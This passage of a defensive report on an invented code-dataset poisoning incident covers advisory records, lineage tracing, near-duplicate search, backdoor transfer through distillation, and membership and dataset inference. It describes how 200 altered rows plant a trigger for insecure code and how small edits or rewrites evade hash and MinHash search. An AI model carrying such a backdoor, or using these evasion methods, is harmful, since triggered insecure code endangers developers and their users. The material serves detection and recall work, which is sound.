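| Known derived datasets | `other-lab/merged-code` (200 bad rows); `student/code-small` (19 bad rows) |
| Advice | Stop using the bad revision and change any pin to the clean one; search derived data for the hashes; treat models trained on the bad rows as suspect until someone has tested them |
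| Status | Confirmed 2 September 2026; intent unknown; trigger withheld until 1 December 2026 |

The identifier gives everyone the same name for the problem. The record can be published before an authority decides whether to assign a CVE ID. If the authority later assigns one, listing it as an alias lets programs connect it to the record.

A dataset's address on a hub has to include the owner's name, because different accounts can publish datasets with the same title. CVE records can already hold the address of a collection and the name of a package within it, and these fields would suit the hub's address and the dataset's name.

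Two revisions are enough to mark the bad part of the original's history. If *b* is the first bad revision and *c* is the first clean one after it, revision *r* is affected when

$$b \preceq r \quad \text{and} \quad c \not\preceq r$$

where *x* ⪯ *y* means that *x* is either *y* itself or one of its ancestors. A side branch that started from the bad revision and never took in the correction therefore stays on the list. If the maintainer rewrites the history and the clean revision gets a new hash, someone has to add the new hash to the record.

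This test fails when someone copies the rows into another dataset, because the copy has its own name and its commits don't descend from *b*. Dates don't help much either, since a dataset from April may contain the clean first revision, while one from June may contain the bad second revision from an old download. Both dataset cards could correctly list `example-lab/code-requests` as the source.

For copies, the record needs the fingerprints of the rows themselves. A program can calculate the hash of every row in a derived dataset and count the matches:

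$$k = |H(D) \cap B|$$

Here *H(D)* is the set of hashes from the derived dataset and *B* is the set of 200 bad ones. The count is more useful than a yes or no because people often copy only part of a dataset. A random tenth of the second revision would contain about 20 bad rows, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing none. A random hundredth would contain about two, with a 13% chance of containing none. The maintainer of a copy with two bad rows should still delete them, but a model trained on that copy is a less urgent concern than one trained on all 200.

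Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, so the record has to specify how to prepare the text, for example by removing spaces at the ends of lines. Separate hashes for requests and answers help when someone has rewritten only one of them. A match on just one is weaker evidence, though, because the attacker may have kept some of the original requests, which also appear in the clean first revision. If someone has reworded both, the program finds nothing, so a count of zero doesn't prove that a dataset is clean.

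The record should describe the kind of harm specifically enough for a developer to judge whether it matters. CVE records must give a type or cause, but the CWE catalogue's four AI-specific weaknesses cover manipulated inputs, unchecked output, prompt injection and badly chosen settings, not poisoned training data. An authority could use the catalogue's general entry for embedded malicious code, or leave the type out for now if it can't determine one.

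The example has no severity score. Software vulnerabilities are usually scored from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based largely on how easy they are to exploit and what damage that does. Fazelnia and colleagues argue that CVSS misses indirect effects such as worse decisions, and that a fixed score can't account for a model that changes as it learns. Their own sample record illustrates the difficulty. They gave a critical score of 9.0 to an attack that reveals whether particular data was in a model's training set, although the attacker needs similar data and repeated access to the model. They acknowledge that a reliable scoring method still requires research.

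Scoring a dataset is even harder because the damage depends partly on how each developer trains, as Wang and colleagues found. Test results are more informative than a score, provided the record lists which models the testers used and how they trained them.

Good evidence also protects against false reports, already a problem for software. Participants at the July 2026 forum complained about duplicates, false positives and invented findings in reports written with AI (CVE Program, 2026). Speakers asked for short reports with a demonstration that the maintainer could reproduce. For a dataset, the report could include a list of the changed rows and a script that trains a small test model. This would stop many careless reports, and anyone trying to damage a rival's dataset would have to fake results that others could check.

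Publishing the trigger is a harder decision because it would help attackers as well as owners who want to test their models. CVE rules require a description and a public reference, but neither has to include attack instructions. The example therefore publishes the hashes but withholds the trigger for three months.

This protection is limited. Someone who has never seen the rows learns nothing useful from the hashes, but anyone with the second revision can use them to find the 200 altered rows and read the trigger. Withholding the hashes as well would hardly help, because comparing the first two revisions identifies the same rows. It would also prevent the maintainers of derived datasets from searching for the bad rows. Publishing the hashes seems better, ideally just after the hub has blocked the bad revision.

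The known derived datasets and the status will probably change most often, because each new search may add a dataset and new evidence may show that the report was wrong. CVE practice is a sensible model for handling disagreements. A disputed record stays public with a "disputed" tag and an explanation, while an authority that finds no vulnerability can reject the record but must explain why. Keeping disputed records visible is especially important for datasets, since the person disputing a report could be the one who planted the rows.

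## Tracing datasets and models that name the compromised source

The example record of the 200 altered rows lists two derived datasets, `other-lab/merged-code` and `student/code-small`. In a real incident, investigators would first have to find the datasets that contain the bad rows. They would then look for downstream models, meaning models trained on any of those datasets or built from another model that was. If they missed a derived dataset, they would also miss the models whose makers named only that dataset.

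### Working back through the documentation

People who build a dataset from others often mention it on the dataset's page, in a paper or in a blog post, but there is no fixed format. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used AI agents (language models that work through a task in several steps) to collect these mentions and reconstruct each dataset's lineage, the record of which sources its makers drew on. Their system keeps a queue of datasets and takes each one through four steps:

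1. A program checks that the dataset exists on Hugging Face, dates from after 2020 and hasn't already been through the process.
2. One agent reads the dataset's page and looks for links to papers, code repositories and blog posts. Other agents fetch those documents and strip out the irrelevant parts.
3. Further agents pick out the datasets that the makers actually used, ignoring any mentioned only as a test or for comparison. For each source they note the evidence, how the makers used it and how confident the agent is.
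4. A last agent merges duplicates, turns informal names into full hub addresses and drops links that lack evidence or in which the source is newer than the dataset supposedly built from it. The sources then join the queue.

People review the agents' least certain links. Tracing stops at datasets that are too old or have no identifiable source.

Li and colleagues started from 83 popular datasets and found 971 links among 430 datasets. The 98 code datasets had an average depth of 2.12, so a typical one was about two rounds of copying or rewriting away from its original sources. General-purpose datasets averaged 1.05.

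Some datasets trace back to a source through several links. CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a popular code instruction dataset, traces back to CodeAlpaca-20k by two routes, one with four links and the other with two. If someone had poisoned CodeAlpaca-20k, the bad rows could have arrived by both routes.

Li and colleagues start from a dataset and look for its sources, whereas investigators handling a recall start from a source and need to find everything built from it. They can follow the links backwards, but only among datasets that the system has already visited. CodeAlpaca-20k has six direct descendants in the graph, and the true number is probably higher, since the graph covers 430 of the hub's 1.5 million datasets. A small copy like `student/code-small` probably wouldn't appear in it. To find such copies, investigators would have to run the system on every code dataset published or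 updated after the bad revision appeared on 1 March.

Tracing would be quicker if somebody had built the lineage graph before the incident. The system can trace new datasets as they appear, and the same laboratory already offers a public tool for exploring dataset lineage as part of *OpenDataArena* (2025), a platform for comparing training datasets.

The rule about dates would need to change for a recall. A dataset first published in 2024 might add rows from a newer source in an update, and the system would then discard a genuine link because the source looked too recent.

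More fundamentally, the system can't find a source that a dataset's makers forgot to mention or chose to hide, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A link also identifies the source dataset but not the revision, so investigators would still have to check each candidate for the bad rows.

### Rows that travel unseen

A dataset's makers may not know everything it has inherited from other datasets. Li and colleagues searched training datasets for questions from public benchmarks, which shouldn't be there because a model that has already seen the questions gets an inflated score. The makers of one training dataset, Caco-1.3M, hadn't directly included Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,406 competition problems, but the dataset contained 1,672 (37.95%) of those problems. They came from two other datasets that contained much of the benchmark.

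Those 1,672 questions make up about 0.13% of Caco-1.3M, roughly half the share of altered rows in the invented dataset. Someone reading a sample of the rows would probably have missed them. The researchers could find them because they had the complete list of benchmark questions. An advisory with row hashes would likewise give investigators a complete list of bad rows.

The comparison with poisoned data is imperfect because Li and colleagues matched only the questions. Their result shows that questions can pass through several datasets word for word, but the original answers may not have come with them.

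Filtering also reduces the number of inherited rows. DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset, one of Caco-1.3M's two sources, contained 3,502 of the benchmark questions, while Light-R1-SFTData, two links further down a different path, contained only 122.

### Searching for the rows themselves

Comparing row hashes, which the example record allows, is the most precise check. Li and colleagues used this method to find repeated rows, but they computed one hash for each complete row, so it can't match a row whose answer someone has replaced.

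Near-duplicate search can find rows that someone has changed slightly. A program splits each text into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, and calculates the similarity of two texts as

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where *A* and *B* are the sets of runs in the two texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no run in common score 0.

Comparing all the runs for every pair of rows would take too long, so programs usually estimate the score with a method called MinHash. The program applies a hash function to every run in a text and keeps the smallest result. The probability that two texts have the same smallest result equals *J*, so the program repeats this with many hash functions and uses the share that match as its estimate. With 128 functions, the estimate is typically within about 4 percentage points of the true score.

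Li and colleagues used 128 functions, runs of eight and a threshold of 0.7 to remove duplicates from a dataset of their own. These settings would miss many edited copies of poisoned code. If the runs are eight words long, a 100-word answer has 93 of them, and changing one word in the middle alters eight. The similarity to the original then falls to 85/101, or 0.84. Two changes far apart lower it to 0.71, and three lower it to 0.59, which is below the threshold. Renaming a variable that appears three times could therefore hide a poisoned answer from the search.

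A lower threshold would catch more edited copies but also produce more false matches. Even at 0.7, the search can flag clean rows along with poisoned ones, because a planted answer may differ from the safe original by a single function call. The two versions would then have a similarity of about 0.84, so someone would still have to check which one each flagged row contains.

| Change to the rows | Match by row hash | Near-duplicate search |
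|---|---|---|
| Filtering or sampling | Finds every bad row that remains | Finds the bad rows that remain, and similar clean ones |
| A new layout, such as an added line of instructions | Works only if the program first extracts the original text | Usually works for longer rows |
| A few edited words or renamed variables | Fails for the part that changed | Works if there are very few edits |
| New answers to the same requests | Finds only the requests | Finds only the requests |
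| Translation of the requests | Can still find the answers if the code stayed the same | Can still find the answers |
| A model's rewrite of both parts | Fails | Mostly fails |

Lineage is most useful in the last case, because a documented link to the source remains however much the data has been rewritten. Li and colleagues' system also records how each maker used a source, such as by copying it or rewriting its questions, which would help investigators choose a search method. But the system may label a link as a direct copy by default when the documentation is vague, so the absence of bad hashes in a dataset with that label isn't enough to clear it.

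### When planted behaviour survives a rewrite

A dataset may still be dangerous even if none of its rows match the compromised source. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted behaviour that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. But they designed the attack to get past such defences, so the result doesn't show that ordinary insecure answers would survive paraphrasing.

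Many dataset makers keep an existing dataset's requests but have a model write new answers. Training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher) is called distillation. If the teacher is clean, it should answer a request containing the trigger like any other, so the new dataset no longer pairs the trigger with insecure code. But the teacher may itself have learned the backdoor from the bad revision.

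Two recent studies tested what a student model learns from a backdoored teacher that refuses any request containing the trigger. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained students without any poisoned examples. When the students learned only from the teacher's text, their refusal rate on requests with the trigger rose by an average of only 0.37 percentage points. Other students learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token. Their refusal rate on requests with the trigger averaged 57.5% when they trained on ordinary instructions, with one student reaching 85.5%, but only 5% when they trained on requests for number sequences. These figures are for the trigger that transferred best.

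The results were different when the trigger stayed in some of the requests. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 requests, 150 of which contained the trigger. With the trigger at the end of the request, small Qwen students that learned only from the teacher's text refused 62% of the time. Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher, on human-written answers plus the 150 poisoned rows, refused 87% to 93% of the time. But when the trigger appeared at random places in the request, Qwen students refused only 16% of the time, even with access to the teacher's probabilities, and they refused about as often when the request contained a different odd string.

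Investigators should therefore be most suspicious of a dataset that still contains the trigger and has new answers written by a compromised model. They should also treat a compromised teacher model as a parent of its students, because a student trained to copy the teacher's probabilities can pick up the backdoor even if its training data contains no bad rows. The exact rates may not apply to code, since both studies used a fixed refusal rather than insecure programs.

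### Finding the models

Once investigators have a list of affected datasets, they can look for the models trained on them. Model cards on Hugging Face have two tags that a program can search. The `datasets` tag lists a model's training datasets, and the `base_model` tag names the model it was built from. Investigators start with every model that lists an affected dataset, add every model that names one of those as its base, and repeat the second step until no new models turn up. They can then search for the datasets' names in the text of model cards, in papers, and in training configuration files, which hold the settings for a training run.

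Most models have neither tag. For their study of licences, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the details of all 1,922,385 models on the hub in August 2025. Of these, 136,890 (7.1%) had a `datasets` tag and 568,496 (29.6%) had a `base_model` tag.

Even a completed tag may not identify the dataset. Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 different dataset names in the models they examined more closely, and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the hub. Many makers leave out the owner's name. Anyone recalling `example-lab/code-requests` should therefore also search for `code-requests` alone, and then work out which dataset each maker meant.

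Following the `base_model` tags makes it possible to trace many more models. Jewitt and colleagues took the models with at least one user "like", added the models they were built from, and counted a model as traceable if it or any of its ancestors listed a dataset. Of these 152,246 models, 39,942 (26%) were traceable. Part of the improvement probably comes from leaving out models that nobody had liked, since their makers may document them less carefully.

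Chains of models can be long. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) started with the models used in 3,859 applications on Hugging Face and followed the fine-tuning links in both directions. It found 109,211 models, 90.1% of which traced back to 161 original models, and the longest chain had a depth of 40. If one of the most popular models had been trained on a compromised dataset, the tags could lead to thousands of descendants. Some of these might no longer have the backdoor, so the tags would only identify models that could be affected.

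Ma and colleagues had much less success with datasets. Only 308 of the applications named their datasets directly. The team found most of the others by having a language model read the model descriptions and checking its answers by hand. Among the resulting 2,406 datasets, they could identify only 68 links from one dataset to another, and no chain had more than one link.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found 971 links among 430 datasets. They started from influential datasets, which often have a paper explaining how they were built, and used agents to read those papers. In the earlier study, nearly three-quarters of the datasets had no more than 10 downloads. The earlier study's low count is therefore better evidence of poor documentation than of people rarely reusing datasets.

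Researchers can also try to infer missing links between models. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), filling in missing information about models raised the number of parent-child pairs from 35,101 to 141,669. Anyone using the additional pairs in a recall would need to check them, because an inferred parent could be wrong.

A student model's `base_model` tag may name only the model its maker started from, not the teacher. Investigators looking for students of a compromised teacher would therefore mostly have to rely on papers and the text of model cards.

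### Why makers and users lose track

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent.

Those who did so were often checking that they could legally use the model. Users also wanted to know how reliable it was and whether its data was biased. When asked for their three main concerns about reusing a model, only 12% of publishers and 9.5% of users chose the origin of its datasets.

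| Obstacle to tracing a model | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across several sites | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Creators did not document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping adaptations | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| No clear link from a model to its parent | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format for lineage | 34.0% | 27.4% |

Publishers and users also disagree about where information belongs. About two-thirds of publishers put the training configuration in a README file (a general description of a project), but users most often expected to find it in a separate configuration file, so a recall search has to check both.

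Nearly two-thirds of the publishers surveyed said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, while only about one in eight said the same of proprietary datasets. Software that filled in the tags during training would therefore probably help more than another request for openness. However, only about 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users contacted took part in the survey, and the people most determined to keep their data secret may not have answered.

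When they suspected that a parent model had a security flaw or a bias, both groups in the survey relied more on testing how their own models behaved than on tracing which ones came from that parent. Testing is reasonable for a flaw that shows up in ordinary use, but the usual tests would probably miss a backdoor.

Some standards bodies and companies want makers to publish an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the data, models and software that went into a system. If the list included dataset revisions, a recall could work much like a software package alert. But 60% of publishers expected resistance to a mandatory standard for such lists, and none chose a tool for generating them as a useful improvement. One publisher compared tracking every data source to having to "count every grain of sand on a beach". Users worried that the tools would produce incomplete or invented entries.

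### Why twelve declared models don't mean 169

Suppose a search finds 12 models that list `example-lab/code-requests` in their `datasets` tag. Since 7.1% of models on the hub declare a dataset, it is tempting to estimate the total number of users by division:

$$\frac{12}{0.071} \approx 169$$

The 7.1% that Jewitt and colleagues measured is the share of all models on the hub that declare any dataset, but the calculation requires the share of this dataset's users who declared it. Many models on the hub had no public dataset to declare, for example because their makers used private data or only compressed an existing model. If a quarter of the models had used a public dataset, the rate of declaration among them would be 28.4%, and the estimate would drop to 42. An earlier study that Jewitt and colleagues cite found that about 14% of models declared their training data, which would give an estimate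 of 86.

Whether people declare a dataset also depends on the dataset and on who uses it. A respected group that asks for credit on its dataset's page may attract careful users, most of whom fill in the tag. In that case there might be only 15 or 20 users in total. But companies may train models for their own products and never upload them, so those models aren't among the hub's 1.9 million. People who trained on `other-lab/merged-code` may have declared only that dataset. Some model makers might remove the tag after a warning to avoid awkward questions. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured them. Jewitt and colleagues avoided extrapolating their results on licence notices for a similar reason.

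Chance adds further uncertainty because 12 is a small number. Even if each user independently had exactly a 7.1% probability of declaring the dataset, the true total could plausibly be from about 90 to 300.

None of these figures estimates how many models are compromised. The tag doesn't identify the dataset revision, so some of the 12 makers may have used clean data. A model's date rules out the compromised revision only if its maker finished it before 1 March. An advisory should report 12 declared models, give the number of makers who have confirmed their revision, and state that the total number of compromised models is unknown.

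### Signed claims about lineage

A company might be willing to say whether it used a compromised dataset without revealing everything else it trained on. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, propose signed claims about lineage that programs can check and that don't expose proprietary details. They give the example of LAION-5B. After illegal images were found in that dataset, no software could list the models trained on it.

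They say two things are missing, one of which is a format that can represent how developers build AI models. Existing systems for signing software records, such as SLSA and in-toto, assume that each product has a single parent and that repeating the same steps gives the same result. But a model may have multiple parents, such as a base model, a teacher and several datasets, and two training runs on identical data produce different weights.

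There is also no agreement on what each company has to sign, in how much detail, and who may read it. Companies have reasons not to disclose this information. Their data licences may forbid it, their training methods may be trade secrets, and admitting that they used a dataset could expose them to lawsuits. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore expect that some disclosures will eventually require pressure from regulators or customers.

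They don't specify the cryptography, but existing techniques could do part of the job. Before training, a company could hash every row, sort the hashes and combine them into a single value, which it signs and publishes. That value reveals nothing useful about the data. If an advisory later lists 200 bad hashes, the company can show, for each one, the two neighbouring hashes in its sorted list that the bad hash would fall between. A few additional hashes prove that the two are neighbours in the list behind the published value. Anyone could then confirm that the bad row isn't in the list, and the company would reveal only a few hundred hashes and none of its rows.

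The company would have to publish the value before anyone knew about the poisoning, or it could drop the bad rows from its list. The proof would also cover only exact copies of the bad rows.

A more serious problem is that a valid signature proves who made a claim, not that it is true. A company could train on rows that it left out of the list. An outsider can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and confirming that the result is identical, but this doesn't work for a model because training isn't exactly repeatable. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking the repeatable steps, such as data preparation, by repeating them and comparing the results, and relying on other evidence only for the training itself. That evidence might come from secure hardware that records what ran on it, but they note that this doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training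 runs.

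## Testing models whose makers do not say what they trained on

When a model card names no training data, an investigator has to test the model itself. Suppose the investigator in the invented incident has the 200 altered rows and the trigger, and wants to check a code model with an empty card. The investigator needs to find out both whether the model trained on the second revision and whether it writes insecure code when given the trigger. Neither implies the other, because a model can train on the altered rows without picking up the backdoor, or get the backdoor from a parent or teacher model without training on the dataset.

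The choice of test depends on the tester's access to the model. Anyone can inspect the weights of a downloadable model and calculate the probability it gives to each token, but a paid service may return only text.

| Test | What it can show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking with the known trigger | The model learned the planted behaviour | Text |
| Looking for memorised rows | The model trained on those rows or copies of them | Text |
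| Membership inference | The model probably trained on a given row | Token probabilities |
| Dataset inference | The model probably trained on the dataset | Token probabilities, or text for some methods |
| Marks placed in advance | The model trained on the marked data | Text or token probabilities, depending on the mark |
| Comparing weights | The model shares ancestry with a compromised one | Weights of both models |
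| Scanning for an unknown trigger | The model has a backdoor | Weights, or text if the investigator knows the type of flaw |

### Asking with the trigger

If the investigator knows the trigger, the simplest test is to use it. The investigator writes 100 requests like those in the altered rows, sends each one with and without the trigger, and checks the answers for security flaws.

Suppose 5 answers are insecure without the trigger and 25 with it, and that 3 requests get an insecure answer both times. Then 22 requests went from secure to insecure when the trigger was added, and 2 went the other way. If the trigger had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability of at least 22 of the 24 changes being for the worse would be

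$$\frac{\binom{24}{22}+\binom{24}{23}+\binom{24}{24}}{2^{24}} = \frac{301}{16{,}777{,}216}$$

or about 1 in 56,000.

The investigator should then repeat the test with harmless strings, in case any odd text makes the model's output worse. Code models can also react to words that nobody planted. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) calls these natural backdoors. They arise when an ordinary identifier happens to appear with a particular output in the training data.

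A trigger doesn't always have to be exact to set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried random fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. A single token set off the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, about half the time, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the request made little difference, and that other words worked too. An investigator with only part of a trigger may therefore still be able to set off the backdoor. But the harmless strings used for comparison should look nothing like the trigger, or they may set it off too.

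A negative result is less informative. If the backdoor works on only 5% of suitable requests, a test with 50 such requests has an 8% chance of missing it. Planted insecure code is usually tied to a particular task, so requests for other kinds of code could miss it every time. A model that passes may still have trained on the altered rows.

### Looking for memorised rows

The clearest evidence that a model was trained on a compromised dataset is that it continues an altered row word for word when an investigator enters the beginning. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, accept this as sound evidence if the passage is long, perhaps 50 tokens, and hard to predict, and the prompt doesn't reveal it. Ordinary code is often too predictable, since many programmers would write the same loop, so a misspelt comment or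 a strange variable name is better evidence.

Models can also leak rows that the investigator doesn't have. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted backdoored models with only the marker that opens a user's turn and collected the output under 510 combinations of sampling settings. Twelve Phi-4-mini models leaked a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones and reproduced the poisoned ones more accurately. Leaked poisoned examples would be very useful in the invented incident, where only the altered rows distinguish the second revision from the others. However, the team trained these models until they stopped improving, and a model that saw each row once would probably leak less.

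*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) found that fine-tuning data was easier to extract from smaller code models than from larger ones. Licence text was among the most memorised material, but the same licences appear in thousands of projects, so a model that reproduces one doesn't reveal which dataset it was trained on.

If a model recites a row, that doesn't identify the dataset for certain, because the model may have learned the row from a copy merged into another dataset. This matters less in a recall than it would in a lawsuit over one particular dataset, because the model has still trained on a bad row.

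### Scoring single rows

Most models can't reproduce most of their training data, but they may still assign it slightly higher probability than other text. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a given record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea and tested it on classification models from Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

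For a language model, the basic score is the average log probability of the row's tokens:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in row *x*. The score is the negative of the average training loss per token, so a higher score means the model assigned higher probability to the row's tokens. The investigator flags rows that score above a threshold.

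Simple code gets a high score from almost any model, whether or not the model was trained on it. Some versions of the test therefore divide the score by the row's compressed length, which is small for repetitive text. Others use only the least likely tokens, or subtract the score another model gives the same row.

Researchers often report a test's accuracy as its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training row scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

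Many early results were unreliable because the training rows and the unseen rows differed in ways other than whether the model had trained on them. Some test sets took the training rows from before 2017 and the unseen rows from after 2023, so a method could do well just by recognising newer topics. To avoid this, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. It matched the two groups on vocabulary, and on date and quality where possible, until a classifier that saw only the text could no longer tell them apart.

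The best of the 18 methods Shi and colleagues tried had an average AUC of 0.68. Among the methods that worked at all, the average was 0.59 for Python files, 0.64 for Java files, and about 0.6 for two sets of fine-tuning conversations. When they stopped matching the groups, the AUC of individual methods changed by as much as 0.42, sometimes downwards. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the AUC of the basic score rose by 0.29, while that of the version that uses compressed length fell by 0.31. A high AUC on a mismatched test set is therefore almost meaningless.

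The signal from pretraining is weak because a model usually sees each row only once, among many others. Fine-tuning often repeats a few thousand rows several times, which should make the signal stronger. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuned models with their base models. Averaging the comparison over a whole row worked poorly, because fine-tuning makes a subject's common terms more probable even in rows the model hasn't seen. They instead moved a short window along the row and counted how often the fine-tuned model predicted the text in the window better than its base model did.

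The method raised the average AUC across eleven datasets to 0.839, from 0.754 for the best earlier method. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unseen rows, it flagged 14.6% of the training rows, up from 5.2%. These results are much better than those for OLMo 2's fine-tuning conversations, perhaps because Chen and colleagues could compare each model with its base. The method is much harder to use if an investigator doesn't know the base or the service doesn't reveal token probabilities.

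Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are AI Coders Snitches?* that "in" almost always follows "for" in a Python loop, so a model that gives it a high probability provides little evidence of what it trained on. The tests can also miss edited copies, as a near-duplicate search can. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the tests often flag unseen examples that closely resemble training examples. Many code instruction datasets contain similar exercises, so a flagged row may only mean that the model trained on a similar dataset.

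### Pooling many rows

A weak test can become useful when the investigator applies it to many rows, and dataset inference builds on this idea. If Chen and colleagues' method performed equally well on the 200 altered rows, it would flag about 29 of them in a model that had trained on them and about 2 in a model that hadn't.

The standard version has four steps:

1. The investigator collects rows from the suspected dataset and comparable rows that the model can't have seen.
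2. Several membership tests score every row.
3. A simple model learns from some of the rows which tests are most useful, and combines them into one score.
4. A t-test on the remaining rows checks whether the suspected rows score higher on average.

The t-test calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar{s}_D - \bar{s}_V}{\sqrt{v_D/n_D + v_V/n_V}}$$

where the bars mark average scores, *v* is the variance of the scores, *n* is the number of rows, and *D* and *V* stand for the suspected and the unseen rows. A large *t* gives a small p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups really had the same average.

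Suppose the combined score has an AUC of only 0.6. With 200 rows in each group and scores that follow a bell curve, *t* would be about 3.6 and the p-value about 1 in 5,000. But pooling also makes the test more sensitive to any other difference between the groups. If the unseen rows were written in a less predictable style, and that alone produced an AUC of 0.6, the test would give the same p-value for a model that had never seen the dataset.

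The test therefore needs comparable rows that the model has not seen, and these are hard to find. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) fine-tuned a model on one author's blog posts and found that even posts held back at random differed measurably from the training posts. It proposes generating the unseen rows with a language model, but acknowledges that generated text may also differ from the original.

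Zhang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that outsiders can't measure how often a test wrongly flags a model, because that would require retraining the model without the suspected data. Testing on unseen rows can't fully replace retraining, because publishing a dataset changes what other people write. A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign the name "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an alternative the author might have chosen, because so many web pages mention it.

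This objection is decisive if the aim is to prove in court that a company used a dataset. It matters less for a recall, because a suspicious result only has to justify further tests. The investigator also wants to find models that learned the bad rows from someone else's copy.

In the invented incident, the investigator also needs to use the 200 altered rows to tell which revision a model was trained on. The other 79,800 rows appear in all three revisions, so pooling them could show only that the model was trained on the dataset. The investigator can compare the altered rows with their original versions from the first revision. Relative to its base, a model trained on the second revision should show a larger increase in preference for the altered answers than for the originals. A model trained on the first should show the reverse, and the third revision contains neither version. The investigator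 would first need to try this on models whose revision is known, because insecure and secure answers may respond differently to fine-tuning in general.

Dataset inference can also work from a model's text output alone. In *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on Dolly, a dataset of 15,011 instructions and answers. The model's answers then nearly matched the dataset's on 869 of the 2,136 classification questions, up from 168 before fine-tuning. Because some answers matched even before fine-tuning, one close match is weak evidence that a model was trained on the dataset, but the total number of matches is informative.

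The full method uses five open models that weren't trained on the dataset, and a copy of each fine-tuned on it. The investigator selects the requests for which fine-tuning moved all five models' answers clearly closer to the dataset's. If the suspect model's answers to most of these requests are clearly closer to the fine-tuned copies' answers than to the originals', the investigator concludes that the suspect was trained on the dataset.

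Zhou and colleagues tested this on four popular instruction datasets with 40 models each, and classified all 160 models correctly. In a harder test, they trained clean models on one half of a dataset and checked them for the other half. They classified 95 of 100 correctly and wrongly flagged the other five as trained on the half they were checked for. The method became unreliable when a model had trained on less than half of the suspected dataset, so it could easily miss a model whose maker had merged a tenth of the invented dataset into their own. The four datasets are also mostly not about code, and the method identifies a dataset but not which revision of it was used.

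### Marks placed in a dataset in advance

A publisher can make later detection more reliable by marking a dataset before releasing it. The simplest mark is a random string. The publisher draws one string from a large set, inserts it into the data, and keeps the rest of the set unpublished. To test a model, an investigator ranks all the strings by how probable the model finds them. If the model never saw the inserted string, its position in the ranking is pure chance, so

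$$\Pr(\text{rank} \le k) \le \frac{k}{M}$$

where *M* is the number of strings in the set. With 1,000 strings, an untrained model has at most a 1% chance of putting the real one in its top ten. Unlike ordinary membership inference, this gives a known limit on false accusations, provided that the string was drawn at random and had no influence on other data.

A trigger is a little like an unplanned mark, and the investigator could rank it against similar strings in the same way. But an attacker probably didn't choose the trigger at random, so the 1% guarantee wouldn't apply.

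Other marks are spread through the whole dataset and show up in the model's answers, so the investigator doesn't need token probabilities. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) edited texts slightly so that randomly chosen pairs of words appeared together more often. They detected the mark in fine-tuned models with a p-value below 0.01, even when marked data made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens.

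*DuCodeMark* (2026) marked code datasets and trained three code models on them. Its t-tests gave significant results for the marked models, most with p-values below 0.00001, but not for the clean ones. *PuzzleMark* (Xiao, 2026) hides the mark in how variable names are joined.

Marks would be especially useful if maintainers gave each revision a different one, because a test could then distinguish the bad revision from the clean ones. But marks can't help with datasets that have already been released. They can also be removed, as *DeCoMa* (2025) showed for code datasets. According to the paper, existing marks for code datasets work by planting a backdoor, usually a harmless one. Someone who removes suspicious patterns from a dataset may therefore delete the marks along with the poison.

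### Comparing a model's weights with its parent's

Once an investigator has confirmed the backdoor in one model, it makes sense to look for others built from it, including those with no `base_model` tag. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only a little, so the parent's weights remain recognisable.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained independently. The test simulates many versions of the models' weights that would be equally likely if they were, then checks whether the real pair is more alike than the simulated ones. It confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

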